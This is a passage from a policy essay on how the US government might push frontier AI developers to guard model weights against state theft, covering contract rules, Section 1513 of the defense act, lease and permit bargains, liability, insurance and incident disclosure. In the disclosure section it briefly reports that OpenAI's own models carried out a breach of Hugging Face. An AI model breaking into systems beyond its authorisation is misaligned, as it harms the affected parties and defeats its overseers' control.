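3. The developer writes a security plan showing that it meets the requirements for that level, and sends it to the office.
4. If the office is satisfied, it grants an authorization to operate, and agencies can then buy the model.
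5. The authorization lasts for a set period, such as two years. During that time the developer scans for flaws, reports incidents, undergoes periodic audits and has its security reassessed after every major change to the model.

| Impact level | Data the model would handle | Security required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personnel or financial records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Law enforcement or critical infrastructure security data | SL4 |
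| High | Secret and Top Secret data | SL5 |

SecureAI includes no fines. If a developer failed to fix a problem, the office could bar it from new federal work, revoke its authorization or alert the other agencies that use its models.

The impact levels depend on the government's data because SecureAI's main purpose is to keep the models that agencies rely on trustworthy. They are therefore a poor guide to which models a thief would want. A company's best model might need only SL2 if agencies used it to sort job applications, while an older model that summarized intelligence reports would need SL5. To protect against theft, the office would also have to consider the value of the model itself.

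The top level would immediately create a problem for the Pentagon. In May 2026, eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). But the security reviews reported in December rated OpenAI at or just below SL3. Under SecureAI, the Pentagon would have to stop using OpenAI's models for secret work, waive the rule, or interpret it as covering only the copy on its own network.

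Reassessment would also be a strain, because developers release new models several times a year and the White House has told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced ones quickly. Officials would be tempted to treat most changes as minor.

### The copy outside the approved cloud

Agencies already use several frontier models through government-approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues point out that this lets developers serve federal customers without applying the full set of security controls to the systems where they build their models.

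Suppose an agency uses a model through an approved cloud service, and an assessor has checked that service's access rules, logs and staff. The developer keeps another copy of the same weights on its research servers, which many more people can access and no federal assessor inspects. A foreign intelligence service would presumably try the research servers first, and the weights it stole there would be just as useful as the cloud copy. It might also find a newer, unreleased model.

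Ordinary contractor rules have a similar gap. They protect sensitive information that a company handles for the government, but the weights of a commercial model usually belong to the developer and are not government information. A contractor could therefore comply fully and still leave its weights exposed. Defense contractors have followed such rules since 2017, and a rule proposed in July 2026 would extend them to civilian contractors, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). SecureAI would improve on these rules by assessing the developer as well as the cloud.

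### A review of what models can do

In May 2026, the advocacy group ARI urged the Trump administration to withhold federal contracts from developers whose models fail a pre-release government review. Under the proposal, officials would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons development (Godoy, 2026, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*). The review would not cover the developer's security, so how well a company protected its model from theft would not affect whether it passed.

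Such a review could still help with security, because officials could use the results to identify which developers most need SL4. A model that can carry out a cyberattack does more damage if it is stolen. The review would also cover most of the relevant companies, since it would apply to any that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. ARI wanted CAISI to lead on the requirements and Congress to create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them. With that office, the proposal would come close to a binding statute.

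### What Congress has told the Pentagon to require

Congress has already ordered the Pentagon to write AI security into its contracts. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, became law on December 18, 2025. It requires the defense secretary to develop a security framework for the AI the Pentagon acquires, then change purchasing rules so that contractors must follow it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMMC for AI?* (2026), called the provision "an important first".

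Section 1513 would close much of the gap that approved cloud services leave. It covers each AI system the Pentagon acquires and everything involved in developing and deploying it, including model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods. It applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such a system under a Pentagon contract.

Under Section 1513's framework, security must be proportional to the national-security risk of the technology being stolen or tampered with, and the most capable systems must be prioritized. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government's own systems for intelligence, weapons and classified work. Section 1513 doesn't specify a RAND level, but it is probably the closest current US law comes to requiring protection against state attackers.

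The definition leaves out models that the Pentagon has not acquired. A developer could sell the Pentagon one model while training a much better successor. A rival state would most like to steal the successor, but the developer could argue that the rules don't yet apply to it. The same defenses might cover both models if they were on the same servers, but a developer could keep them apart to save money.

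The act also gives the Pentagon reasons to require less security. The secretary must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and tailor the rules narrowly to each contractor's work. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect the department to favor speed, citing the line "speed wins" in a January 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

Congress set a deadline of June 16, 2026 for a progress report on the framework, but none for the framework itself. The Pentagon appears not to have issued a rule under section 1513. *AI Framework for CMMC*, a guide written after that deadline by the compliance consultancy Elevate Consult, describes the framework as still in development. The Pentagon also had until August 31 to give Congress a separate review of how it secures its AI, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion piece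 in the Washington Examiner.

Congress wants the framework to build on the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' defenses, but that program is a shaky foundation. The Pentagon has suspended CMMC's move to mandatory outside assessments, apparently in part because companies had trouble meeting the existing standards (Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*). Those standards are much less demanding than SL4. The law firm McDermott stresses that contractors must still assess themselves and report the results, but the 2019 audits had already shown the weakness of self-assessment.

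The defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 may add reporting duties but seems unlikely to set a stronger security standard. By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, would create one Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and another for deploying new models quickly. Its summary lists no successor to the security framework. The draft also has a section 1513, but it concerns autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. In June, Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed guidance for AI contractors on spies and other insider threats. Under its text, no contractor would have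 to adopt any of the guidance.

Sens. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, have a more demanding bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. According to Vincent, it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their models and who has access to the weights, certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. S. 4656, which Gillibrand introduced in June, also lists theft of weights as an incident. In Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks discussed defense-bill language that would require AI contractors to report possible insider threats.

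The Banks and Gillibrand bill would require reporting but leave its security guidance voluntary. The Pentagon would learn which suppliers protect their model weights poorly and could decline to renew their contracts, but the bill would give it no minimum standard to enforce.

### Land and power as bargaining chips

Land and permits have an advantage over contracts because they let the government set conditions for the place where a company trains its models. IFP (2025) proposed this approach in its March advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan. The government would choose "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Officials would speed up environmental permits, give projects priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers, and help finance new power plants.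 In return, AI and computing companies would have to commit to security measures against state attackers.

IFP was responding to the same competitive pressure that supporters of a mandate describe. If spending on security against state attackers gets a company a data center sooner, the spending makes commercial sense.

The proposal is less clear about what security companies would have to provide. IFP suggested adapting existing standards, including CMMC's top level and FedRAMP's strictest tier, but conceded that they don't fully protect AI infrastructure against the most sophisticated attackers. To address this, it wanted officials to help directly with security design, staff screening and break-in tests. That help would be useful, but a company would want to know what it had to build before signing a lease.

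Two months earlier, President Joe Biden had tried a similar bargain in his January 2025 order on AI infrastructure. It offered federal sites for large AI data centers, but companies that leased them would have had to follow security standards that covered model weights. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before anyone had built a data center under it, so it provides no evidence of whether developers would have accepted the terms. Unlike an executive order, a signed lease is a contract, so its security terms could outlast the administration that wrote them.

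A lease's security terms would also have to apply wherever the developer kept its weights, not only at the leased site. Otherwise, the developer could train a model in a well-guarded zone and then copy the weights to ordinary data centers elsewhere to serve customers. This would be harder to arrange if the tenant were a data center company that rented its computers to the developer, because the developer might never sign the lease.

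### What the leverage is worth

In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier developers, each worth up to $200 million. That maximum is about 1.2 percent of Anthropic's $17 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 0.3 percent of a year's revenue at that rate, and the Pentagon may spend less.

The sum looks small next to the cost of security. A good security program would leave the hypothetical company described earlier $200 million a year worse off. At a 30% profit margin on federal contracts, the company would need about $670 million a year in federal business to make up the difference. A $200 million contract would bring in only $60 million in profit, even if the Pentagon spent all of it in one year.

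Faster permits could be worth much more. Suppose, again with invented figures, that they let the same company open a data center six months early, and that the center earns $4 billion a year after running costs. The extra half-year would be worth about $2 billion, enough to cover the net cost of the security program for ten years. Even a quarter of that gain would be more than eight times the profit from the Pentagon contract.

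A company that leases federal land for a data center gets most of the benefit at the start but pays for security every year afterward. Once the data center is running, the government's main threat is to end the lease, which officials might hesitate to do if they consider the company's success important to the country.

Federal business also has benefits beyond the contract price. Classified work gives a developer closer contact with agencies that know about attackers. An authorization could also win over banks, hospitals and allied governments, which can't easily judge a developer's security themselves. Nobody has a reliable figure for either benefit. Authorization would probably help newcomers most, because companies whose models are already in heavy demand need the government's approval much less. But defense contractor rules also cost small firms more in proportion to their size.

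### Anthropic's lost Pentagon business

Anthropic lost Pentagon business in 2026 and kept growing. Early in the year, it clashed with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its Claude models, particularly for surveillance and warfare. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of its May agreements for classified networks, and Vincent reported in October that the dispute was continuing. Anthropic's $17 billion quarter was the first full quarter after the May agreements.

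The dispute is only indirect evidence about security conditions because it had nothing to do with theft. A company might give up a contract over how the military uses its models but accept a demand for better security, especially if it already wanted to improve. Still, the case suggests that the threat of losing a Pentagon contract won't by itself force a leading developer to accept a condition it strongly opposes.

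Excluding a company also weakens the government's influence over its security. The Banks and Gillibrand bill would not require a developer that no longer had large Pentagon deals to report a theft of model weights, however much a foreign intelligence service wanted its models. SecureAI has the same problem, because once officials have revoked an authorization, they have little else to withdraw.

Developers may also worry about what else the government will ask for. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance on using AI purchases to promote "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). That month, 17 former officials asked a federal appeals court to reconsider its decision in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge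 D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). A company deciding whether to build an expensive SL4 facility for federal work has to consider that it could lose that work over something unrelated to security. Congress could reduce this risk by separating the security authorization from other contract terms, so that a developer in a dispute over military uses could keep its authorization and continue selling to other agencies.

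The government may also find it hard to refuse to do business with a company that has a very good model. Trump said in a television interview that Anthropic was "shaping up" and could be of great use. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* predicted that the NSA and other cyber agencies would be early users of Anthropic's Mythos model if the government resumed working with the company. The models most worth protecting from theft are often the ones agencies most want to use, so a threat to stop buying is least believable when made against the developers whose security matters most.

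## Liability, insurance and disclosure instead of set standards

A developer that does not need federal contracts still has to worry about lawsuits, insurance premiums and bad publicity. Some legal writers would rely on these pressures and let each company choose its own defenses.

Advocates of liability have good reasons. A security rule starts to go out of date as soon as officials publish it, and the chemical-plant program went more than ten years without new cybersecurity guidance. A court can instead judge each theft by what a careful company would have known at the time. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) adds that companies may find it harder to capture courts in many states than a single agency. Developers also know their own systems better than a regulator does. A company that expects to pay for a theft has reason to find the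 cheapest measure that works, even if no rulebook lists it. The essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* says advocates hope liability will start a "race to the top" in safety and security, and grants that they have a point.

Even weak liability can change a company's decision. In the earlier invented example, the $400 million security program saved the company only $200 million a year but saved outsiders an average of $2 billion. If the company expected to pay just a tenth of the outsiders' losses, the program would save it another $200 million a year and break even.

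### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbors

| Rule | When the developer pays for harm done with a stolen model | If its security was good |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The victim proves that the developer took too little care and that this caused the harm | It should win |
| Strict liability | The victim proves that the developer's activity caused the harm | It pays anyway |
| Negligence with a safe harbor | The victim proves negligence, and the developer had not met a specified standard | It is safe if it met the standard |

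Negligence law already applies to stolen models in the United States. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* considers an insider who steals a poorly guarded model and uses it to kill many people. The victims could sue the developer for negligence, because companies have a general duty to take reasonable care not to enable such harm. They could not rely on product liability, the special law on defective goods, because the developer never sold or distributed the model. The European Union's new product-liability directive, due to apply this month, probably has a similar gap for unreleased models, because it also deals with products that companies supply.

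Supporters of strict liability want developers to pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they were. Tech Policy Press published an argument for treating advanced AI like dynamite blasting, which can injure bystanders even when everyone takes care. Gabriel Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, expects courts in negligence cases to consider only whether a company followed established practices, not whether it should have built the system at all. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a strict-liability bill for states that would prevent developers from using the defense that a model acted on its own. The Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, recommended strict liability for malicious use of stolen systems. Writing for the group, Arnold (2023) warned in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that existing law could leave some victims of AI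 uncompensated.

A strict liability rule would probably need a statute. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. He also thinks negligence liability can improve AI companies' testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

The case for strict liability is weaker when a state steals a model than when a model misbehaves. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, asks who can reduce the risk that remains after reasonable precautions, and who can insure it. For a developer at SL4, the main remaining risk is a top-priority operation by a foreign state. The developer can't do much more about that risk alone, and insurers don't want to cover it. One clear advantage of strict liability is that victims would not have to reconstruct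 a company's secret defenses to show that those defenses were poor.

A safe harbor would protect developers from liability if they met a standard such as SL4. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts normally treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to escape liability. A legislature would therefore have to specify that meeting the standard was sufficient. Companies would then know what to build, but they would have little legal reason to build anything better, and they would still be protected if the standard fell out of date. A safe harbor also requires someone to write a standard, which supporters of liability hoped to avoid.

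### A stolen model in court

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a frontier model from a developer at SL3 in 2027 and runs the copy in a military laboratory. In 2031 it uses the copy to attack American hospital networks, killing patients and causing $60 billion in damage. The patients' families sue the developer.

People harmed by attackers using a stolen model can't sue the developer without evidence that the theft took place. The developer may not know about it, and the attackers have no reason to reveal which model they used. If US intelligence knows, it may keep quiet to protect a source.

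If the theft becomes public, the families can cite a close precedent. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to a Florida newspaper company and killed an employee, Robert Stevens. His widow alleged that the anthrax came from a poorly secured laboratory. In *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (Anstead, 2008), the Florida Supreme Court said that a laboratory handling such material owes the public reasonable care to prevent its theft and release. The court reasoned that the duty grows with the risk, and that potential victims could hardly protect themselves. A judge could easily apply the same reasoning to a model that can help someone build a weapon, although model weights differ from anthrax and other states need not follow Florida.

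The families must then show that the developer was careless to operate at SL3. The developer would answer that its competitors were at SL3 too. Courts treat falling below industry practice as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that matches weak competitors has a decent but incomplete defense. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for having no working radios, although most of the industry had none.

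Causation is probably the hardest part because it raises two questions. The first is whether better security would have stopped the thieves. Judges sometimes make this easier for victims to prove. Ramakrishnan cites a federal ruling that a jury may infer causation when carelessness raises the chance of a certain kind of accident and that accident happens. The second question is whether the attack would have happened without the stolen model. If the foreign state was seven to ten months behind in 2027, it had probably built a better model of its own long before 2031. The developer could then argue, perhaps correctly, that the theft made no difference to the hospitals.

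The developer would also argue that a foreign government, not the company, attacked the hospitals. But a company can still be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime, especially if it should have guarded against that crime. Developers' own policy documents list theft by states as a risk, so they would struggle to call the theft unforeseeable. Judges have some discretion, however, and some have shielded gun makers from suits over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. They might be even more cautious about imposing liability for a foreign power's military attack.

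Litigation takes years. In *Defendant United States' Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Subject-Matter Jurisdiction* (2011), the U.S. government was still disputing causation in the anthrax case nearly ten years after Stevens died. It settled later that year for $2.5 million. In the hospital case, the filing deadline might pass before anyone discovered the theft, depending on when the filing period begins under state law. The managers who decided against SL4 in 2027 might have left long before a judgment.

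Liability would not cover some of the harm from a stolen model. If a foreign state used the model only to speed up its weapons research, the United States could lose much of its lead without any particular person suffering an injury that tort law recognizes. National-security writers see this loss as the main harm. Liability therefore addresses the disasters that worry safety researchers better than it addresses a shift in the balance of power.

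### When the damages exceed the company's assets

A company cannot pay more than it has, so potential damages beyond its total assets do not add to the deterrent effect of a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programs. In the table, each total is the program's cost plus the average loss. The negligence column assumes that a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care.

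| Program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's total, strict liability | Company's total, negligence | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company does best with the basic program, because better safety mostly reduces losses it could never pay anyway. Under a negligence rule, the advanced program is the cheapest choice, because a company that adopts it avoids all liability. This supports Ramakrishnan's view that negligence works better when a company faces bankruptcy.

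Neither rule gets the company to buy the comprehensive program, which is by far the best for everyone. Even if the court insisted on that program, the company would save $140 million by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. On these figures, negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the middle program but not the comprehensive one, although Ramakrishnan thinks it does so for both. The largest developers have far more than $5 billion, so liability gives them a stronger incentive, but $60 billion in damages would still threaten some of them.

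### Why insurers avoid attacks by states

Insurance could turn the risk of a distant lawsuit into a yearly premium. In underwriting, an insurer estimates how likely a loss is and how large it would be, then decides whether to offer cover and at what price. If 2 percent of similar companies each lose $500 million in a year, the insurer needs an average of $10 million from every company it covers, plus its expenses and profit. It can charge less to a company that passes a break-in test, or refuse one that fails.

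An insurer with several developers as customers would also care about the weakest of them. A post for the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance, where making one house safer also protects its neighbors. An insurer of the whole street therefore has more reason to pay for safety than any one homeowner, and an insurer of all five developers could likewise pay for shared research on defenses. But it would care only about losses it might have to pay, so if no court would award damages for a lost national lead, the premium would not reflect that loss.

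Theft of model weights is hard to underwrite. Frontier developers are few, insurers have no record of past claims, and a shared supplier could expose several companies at once. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns of similar correlated losses for AI agents because so many depend on a few model providers. Insurers also can't examine some of the most capable models. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re raised this problem after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. The risk is even harder to estimate when the attacker is a foreign state, because the likelihood of theft depends on that government's goals in the coming year.

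State attacks can be expensive for insurers. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the US government blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine and disabled about 40,000 computers at Merck, the American drug company. Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, finding that the exclusion did not cover such an attack on a civilian company. The two sides settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could rule.

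Lloyd's of London, the largest specialist insurance market, told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies starting in March 2023. At a minimum, they had to exclude attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. A quiet theft of weights might not meet that test, but a later attack on a country's hospitals could. Some template clauses exclude any cyber operation by a state, which would include the theft.

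Because of the exclusions, the insurer would also save money by showing that a state was behind a theft, while the developer would prefer to blame criminals. The best evidence of who was responsible might be in intelligence files that neither can see.

The AI policies now on sale mostly cover other risks. Armilla, which sells AI liability policies through Lloyd's, offers up to $25 million of cover for problems such as false outputs, data leaks and regulatory violations, according to AI Productivity. That is a little over three hours of Anthropic's revenue at its late-2026 rate. AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policies for companies that build generative models, and SmartSuite says the addition covers risks including sabotage of training data. An ordinary cyber or trade-secret policy might pay for some costs of a theft, but the limits can be low. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes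 the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products, finds that insurers are developing separate AI cover for different types of risk rather than one standard policy. GovAI thinks insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry coordinates. That would be a big improvement, but the forecast is about AI agents rather than espionage.

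### Compulsory cover and the nuclear model

Congress could require every frontier developer to carry insurance. A careless company would then have to satisfy an insurer before it could operate, so the rule might constrain a developer that turns down government help. But the rule would shut down the industry if no insurer offered coverage, and it would achieve almost nothing if a cheap policy with broad exclusions satisfied the law.

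Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to address a similar problem in the nuclear industry. Today the operator of a large reactor site buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The two layers together provide about $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle any costs above that.

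A shared pool would give careful AI developers a direct interest in the security of the weakest one, since they would help pay for the damage if its model were stolen. But the nuclear pool spreads its cost across more than 90 reactors, and there are only a few frontier developers. Five companies would need to promise $3.2 billion each to match the nuclear total. The nuclear scheme also excludes claims that arise from an act of war. An AI version would need different wording, or the government might refuse to pay after a theft by a foreign state, which is the case that worries supporters of a mandate.

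CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop like this for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. It also recommends licensing independent verifiers and speeding up work on standards they can check against. Pairing these measures with a backstop is sensible because a developer that knows the government will cover its worst losses has less reason to prevent them. The government therefore needs some way to judge the developer's security before promising coverage.

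### What disclosure can reveal

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the most useful reporting rule, because it would require developers to report unauthorized access to weights within 72 hours even if nobody has been hurt. The 72 hours would start once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that the access had occurred. The developer could not wait for proof that the thief had used the model, and that proof might never come.

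It is unclear whether the rule covers intruders who use a model without reaching its weights. The group that used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor may never have reached them, and a company could argue that running a model is not "access to" its weights. A regulator would still want to hear about such a break-in, because the next one might go further.

No disclosure rule can make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, according to Reuters reporting cited by Tech Policy Press. OpenAI's own models carried out that breach, and their actions ought to be easier to detect than a foreign spy's.

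Reports under the House bill would go to the government in confidence. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly summary without company names. This would help officials see patterns, but the bill does not require anyone to publish the summary. Insurers might therefore get no data from it, and customers would not learn which developer had lost its weights. Warner's bill in the U.S. Senate would make reporting voluntary, with confidential reports going to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines security incidents to include events that only raise the risk of a compromise, so it could collect near misses that the House bill would not.

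Liability can weaken disclosure by discouraging companies from investigating. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that investigates a danger also creates evidence for people who may sue it. A developer that searches hard for intruders may discover a theft that it then has to report and perhaps pay damages for. The House bill would leave general state law in place, so negligence suits could continue alongside its reporting rules. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general have already asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. Those requests may make other companies' lawyers nervous about what their engineers write down.

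Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on companies that fail to discover or disclose harm they have caused. In aviation, people who promptly report a near miss are generally protected from discipline. Congress could combine the two approaches by limiting the use of prompt reports in lawsuits and increasing damages for companies that hid a theft or never looked for one.

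Published security frameworks can show what a company is trying to achieve, but not whether its defenses work. If a company promises in its framework to stop criminals but doesn't mention states, customers learn something useful. Under the House bill, a developer that significantly changed its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days, so it could not quietly abandon a promise.

Audits can answer part of that question. The House bill would bar auditors from having a financial stake in the developer or being paid according to the result. But it would also protect the licensed verifiers of the largest developers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job. However, a verifier who carelessly approved weak defenses could lose its license but would not have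 to pay the victims, so liability would do little to improve the audits that customers and insurers rely on.

### Whether publishing weaknesses helps thieves

Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, so security researchers usually tell the company first and publish later, often after about 90 days. That delay suits software bugs better than missing SL4 hardware, which could take far longer to design and install. Describing a flaw after the company has fixed it is much less dangerous, and other developers can learn from it.

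Whether to publish an overall rating is a harder question. If the public could see that four developers were at SL4 and one was at SL2, a foreign intelligence service would know which to attack first. But a capable service could probably find the weakest one anyway by testing each company's defenses. Customers, investors and most lawmakers can't do that, so they would gain more from the rating than the service would. A reasonable compromise would be to send the details only to the government and publish whether each developer met a set minimum, after giving it time to fix any failure.

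The House bill already includes some of the rules that a disclosure approach would need. Developers would have to explain each redaction and give the Under Secretary the full text. The federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction in the verifiers' reports as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

### Combining these tools with a standard

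Supporters of a mandate reply that lawsuits and incident reports come only after the weights have been stolen, and that insurance and audits work only if someone can define good security. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the second point about California's law, arguing that it does not stop a company from announcing that it does essentially nothing about a risk.

Some defenders of liability agree that it isn't enough. van der Merwe and colleagues write that if they had to choose, they would probably pick regulation over tort law. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote that article, concluded two years later that the country urgently needs rules that apply before harm occurs. Because the two articles share an author, they are not independent.

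The reply is convincing for theft, because nobody can recall stolen weights. It doesn't show that the standard has to be SL5, or that a standard has to be the only safeguard. Congress could require every frontier developer to reach SL3. Any developer that fell short would face fines, and a court could treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence. Developers with the most capable models could earn a safe harbor from negligence suits by reaching SL4 and passing regular outside tests. They would lose it if they failed to report a theft promptly or to keep up with the regulator's updates to the standard.

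Insurers could then base their prices on the same tests, and a shared pool could charge a company at SL3 more than one at SL4. In the invented example, the company's $400 million program fell $200 million a year short of paying for itself. If the program brought the company up to SL4, a $120 million saving on pool contributions and an $80 million drop in expected legal costs would make up the difference, so the company could no longer save money by leaving its weights easy to steal. It could still choose how to reach SL4.

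## The objection that mandates favor large incumbents

Standards, tests and insurance premiums cost money, and a company the size of Google can pay for them more easily than a startup can. Some startup founders suspect that large companies count on this advantage. At a New York summit that Axios (2026) held in June, Dmitri Mirakyan, co-founder of the startup Creed, complained of people "trying to use regulation to create a wider barrier of entry". He was talking about AI rules in general, but the complaint applies more strongly to a security mandate than to most rules, because security against state attackers is expensive and few people know how to judge it.

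### A bill that doesn't shrink with the company

A developer at SL4 needs specialized hardware, four independent layers of defense and an elite team of testers, whether it has ten thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs every frontier developer $500 million a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue on security, while a company with $1 billion would spend 50 percent.

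| Annual revenue | Share spent if the whole $500 million is fixed | Share spent if only $300 million is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| $10 billion | 5 percent | 3.4 percent |
| $1 billion | 50 percent | 30 percent |

Some costs do grow with the business, since a bigger company has more data centers to protect and more staff to vet. The last column shows what each company would pay if $300 million of the largest company's bill were fixed and the rest rose in proportion to revenue. The smallest company would then pay $304 million, which as a share of revenue is still about 30 times what the largest would pay. It couldn't easily pass this on to customers, because its biggest competitor could cover its own bill by raising prices 1 percent.

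Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) makes the same argument about state AI laws, and says that estimates of their burden wrongly assume costs scale with company size. It cites a cost of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business to comply with California's privacy and cybersecurity rules. Anyone training a frontier model could afford that, so the figure is a poor guide to the effects of requiring SL4.

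Comparing security costs with revenue also overstates the burden on a developer funded mainly by investors. A newcomer with $1 billion in revenue might spend $5 billion a year on chips and staff, so security would add 10 percent to its budget. A mandate would be harder on a company that found a way to match the frontier for a tenth of that spending, because security would double its costs. Such low-cost challengers probably put the most pressure on the leaders' prices, so losing them would be the main competitive harm from a mandate.

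### Who writes the standard

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends its regulation toward private profit and away from the public good. Wei, Ezell and colleagues write in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that companies have gained extensive influence over American debates on regulating general-purpose AI. According to *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate. It credits Adam Thierer, also of R Street, with observing that incumbents often write AI regulation.

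Lawmakers would depend on the companies even more when writing security rules. Hardly anyone outside the largest developers and the intelligence agencies has tried to protect frontier model weights from a state, so an official drafting an SL4 rule would have to ask the companies what is feasible. The companies could benefit even if they misled no one, because a rule requiring what the leaders already do would cost them almost nothing, while a newcomer would have to buy all of it before opening for business. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* describes this problem in CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. A company seeking its first defense award may have to pay for new systems, training and an assessment before it can compete, while established contractors already have compliant networks.

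OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals are mixed evidence for this objection. Both companies ask Congress for a security duty, as they would if they wanted a barrier to competitors or if they worried about theft. If they mainly wanted to keep competitors out, they would presumably ask for something more expensive than the modest duties they proposed. Those duties look more like the opposite kind of capture, in which an industry gets a rule too weak to burden anyone. An SL4 mandate would be costly for both companies too.

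Unless Congress also told it to weigh competition, a regulator judged only on thefts would have a reason to prefer a smaller industry and might not mind if small developers closed. In the earlier example of five developers, bringing the weakest up to the others' level of security raised the chance that nobody lost a model from about 10 percent to 44 percent. Driving that developer out of business would raise it to 52 percent, because the attacker would have one fewer target.

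### Waiting for permission

Suppose Congress forbade developers to train a frontier model until officials had approved their security plans, and approval took six months. An established company would keep selling its current models in the meantime. A newcomer with no product, spending $50 million a month on staff and leased chips, would lose $300 million before it could start training. Newcomers would in effect need a license to compete, and whoever set the pace of approvals would partly decide who entered the market.

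Existing programs have had such queues. Mitch and colleagues found that FedRAMP, which vets cloud services for federal agencies, was so slow to authorize new providers that some agencies used unapproved ones. CMMC had only 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors by late 2025, according to CSIS. The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) counted more than 120,000 small businesses that would have had to comply, though some could have assessed themselves. A frontier regime would have only a handful of applicants, so their number alone wouldn't cause a queue, but a shortage of assessors could, because far fewer people can judge SL4 defenses than can check a machine shop's encryption.

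Tight security could also hurt startups that only build products on other companies' models. If developers had to limit early access to a few vetted partners, large companies would probably get it first. Mehdi Jamei, chief executive of the startup Veris AI, argued at the Axios summit that startups should get access before the public does.

### What happened to small defense contractors

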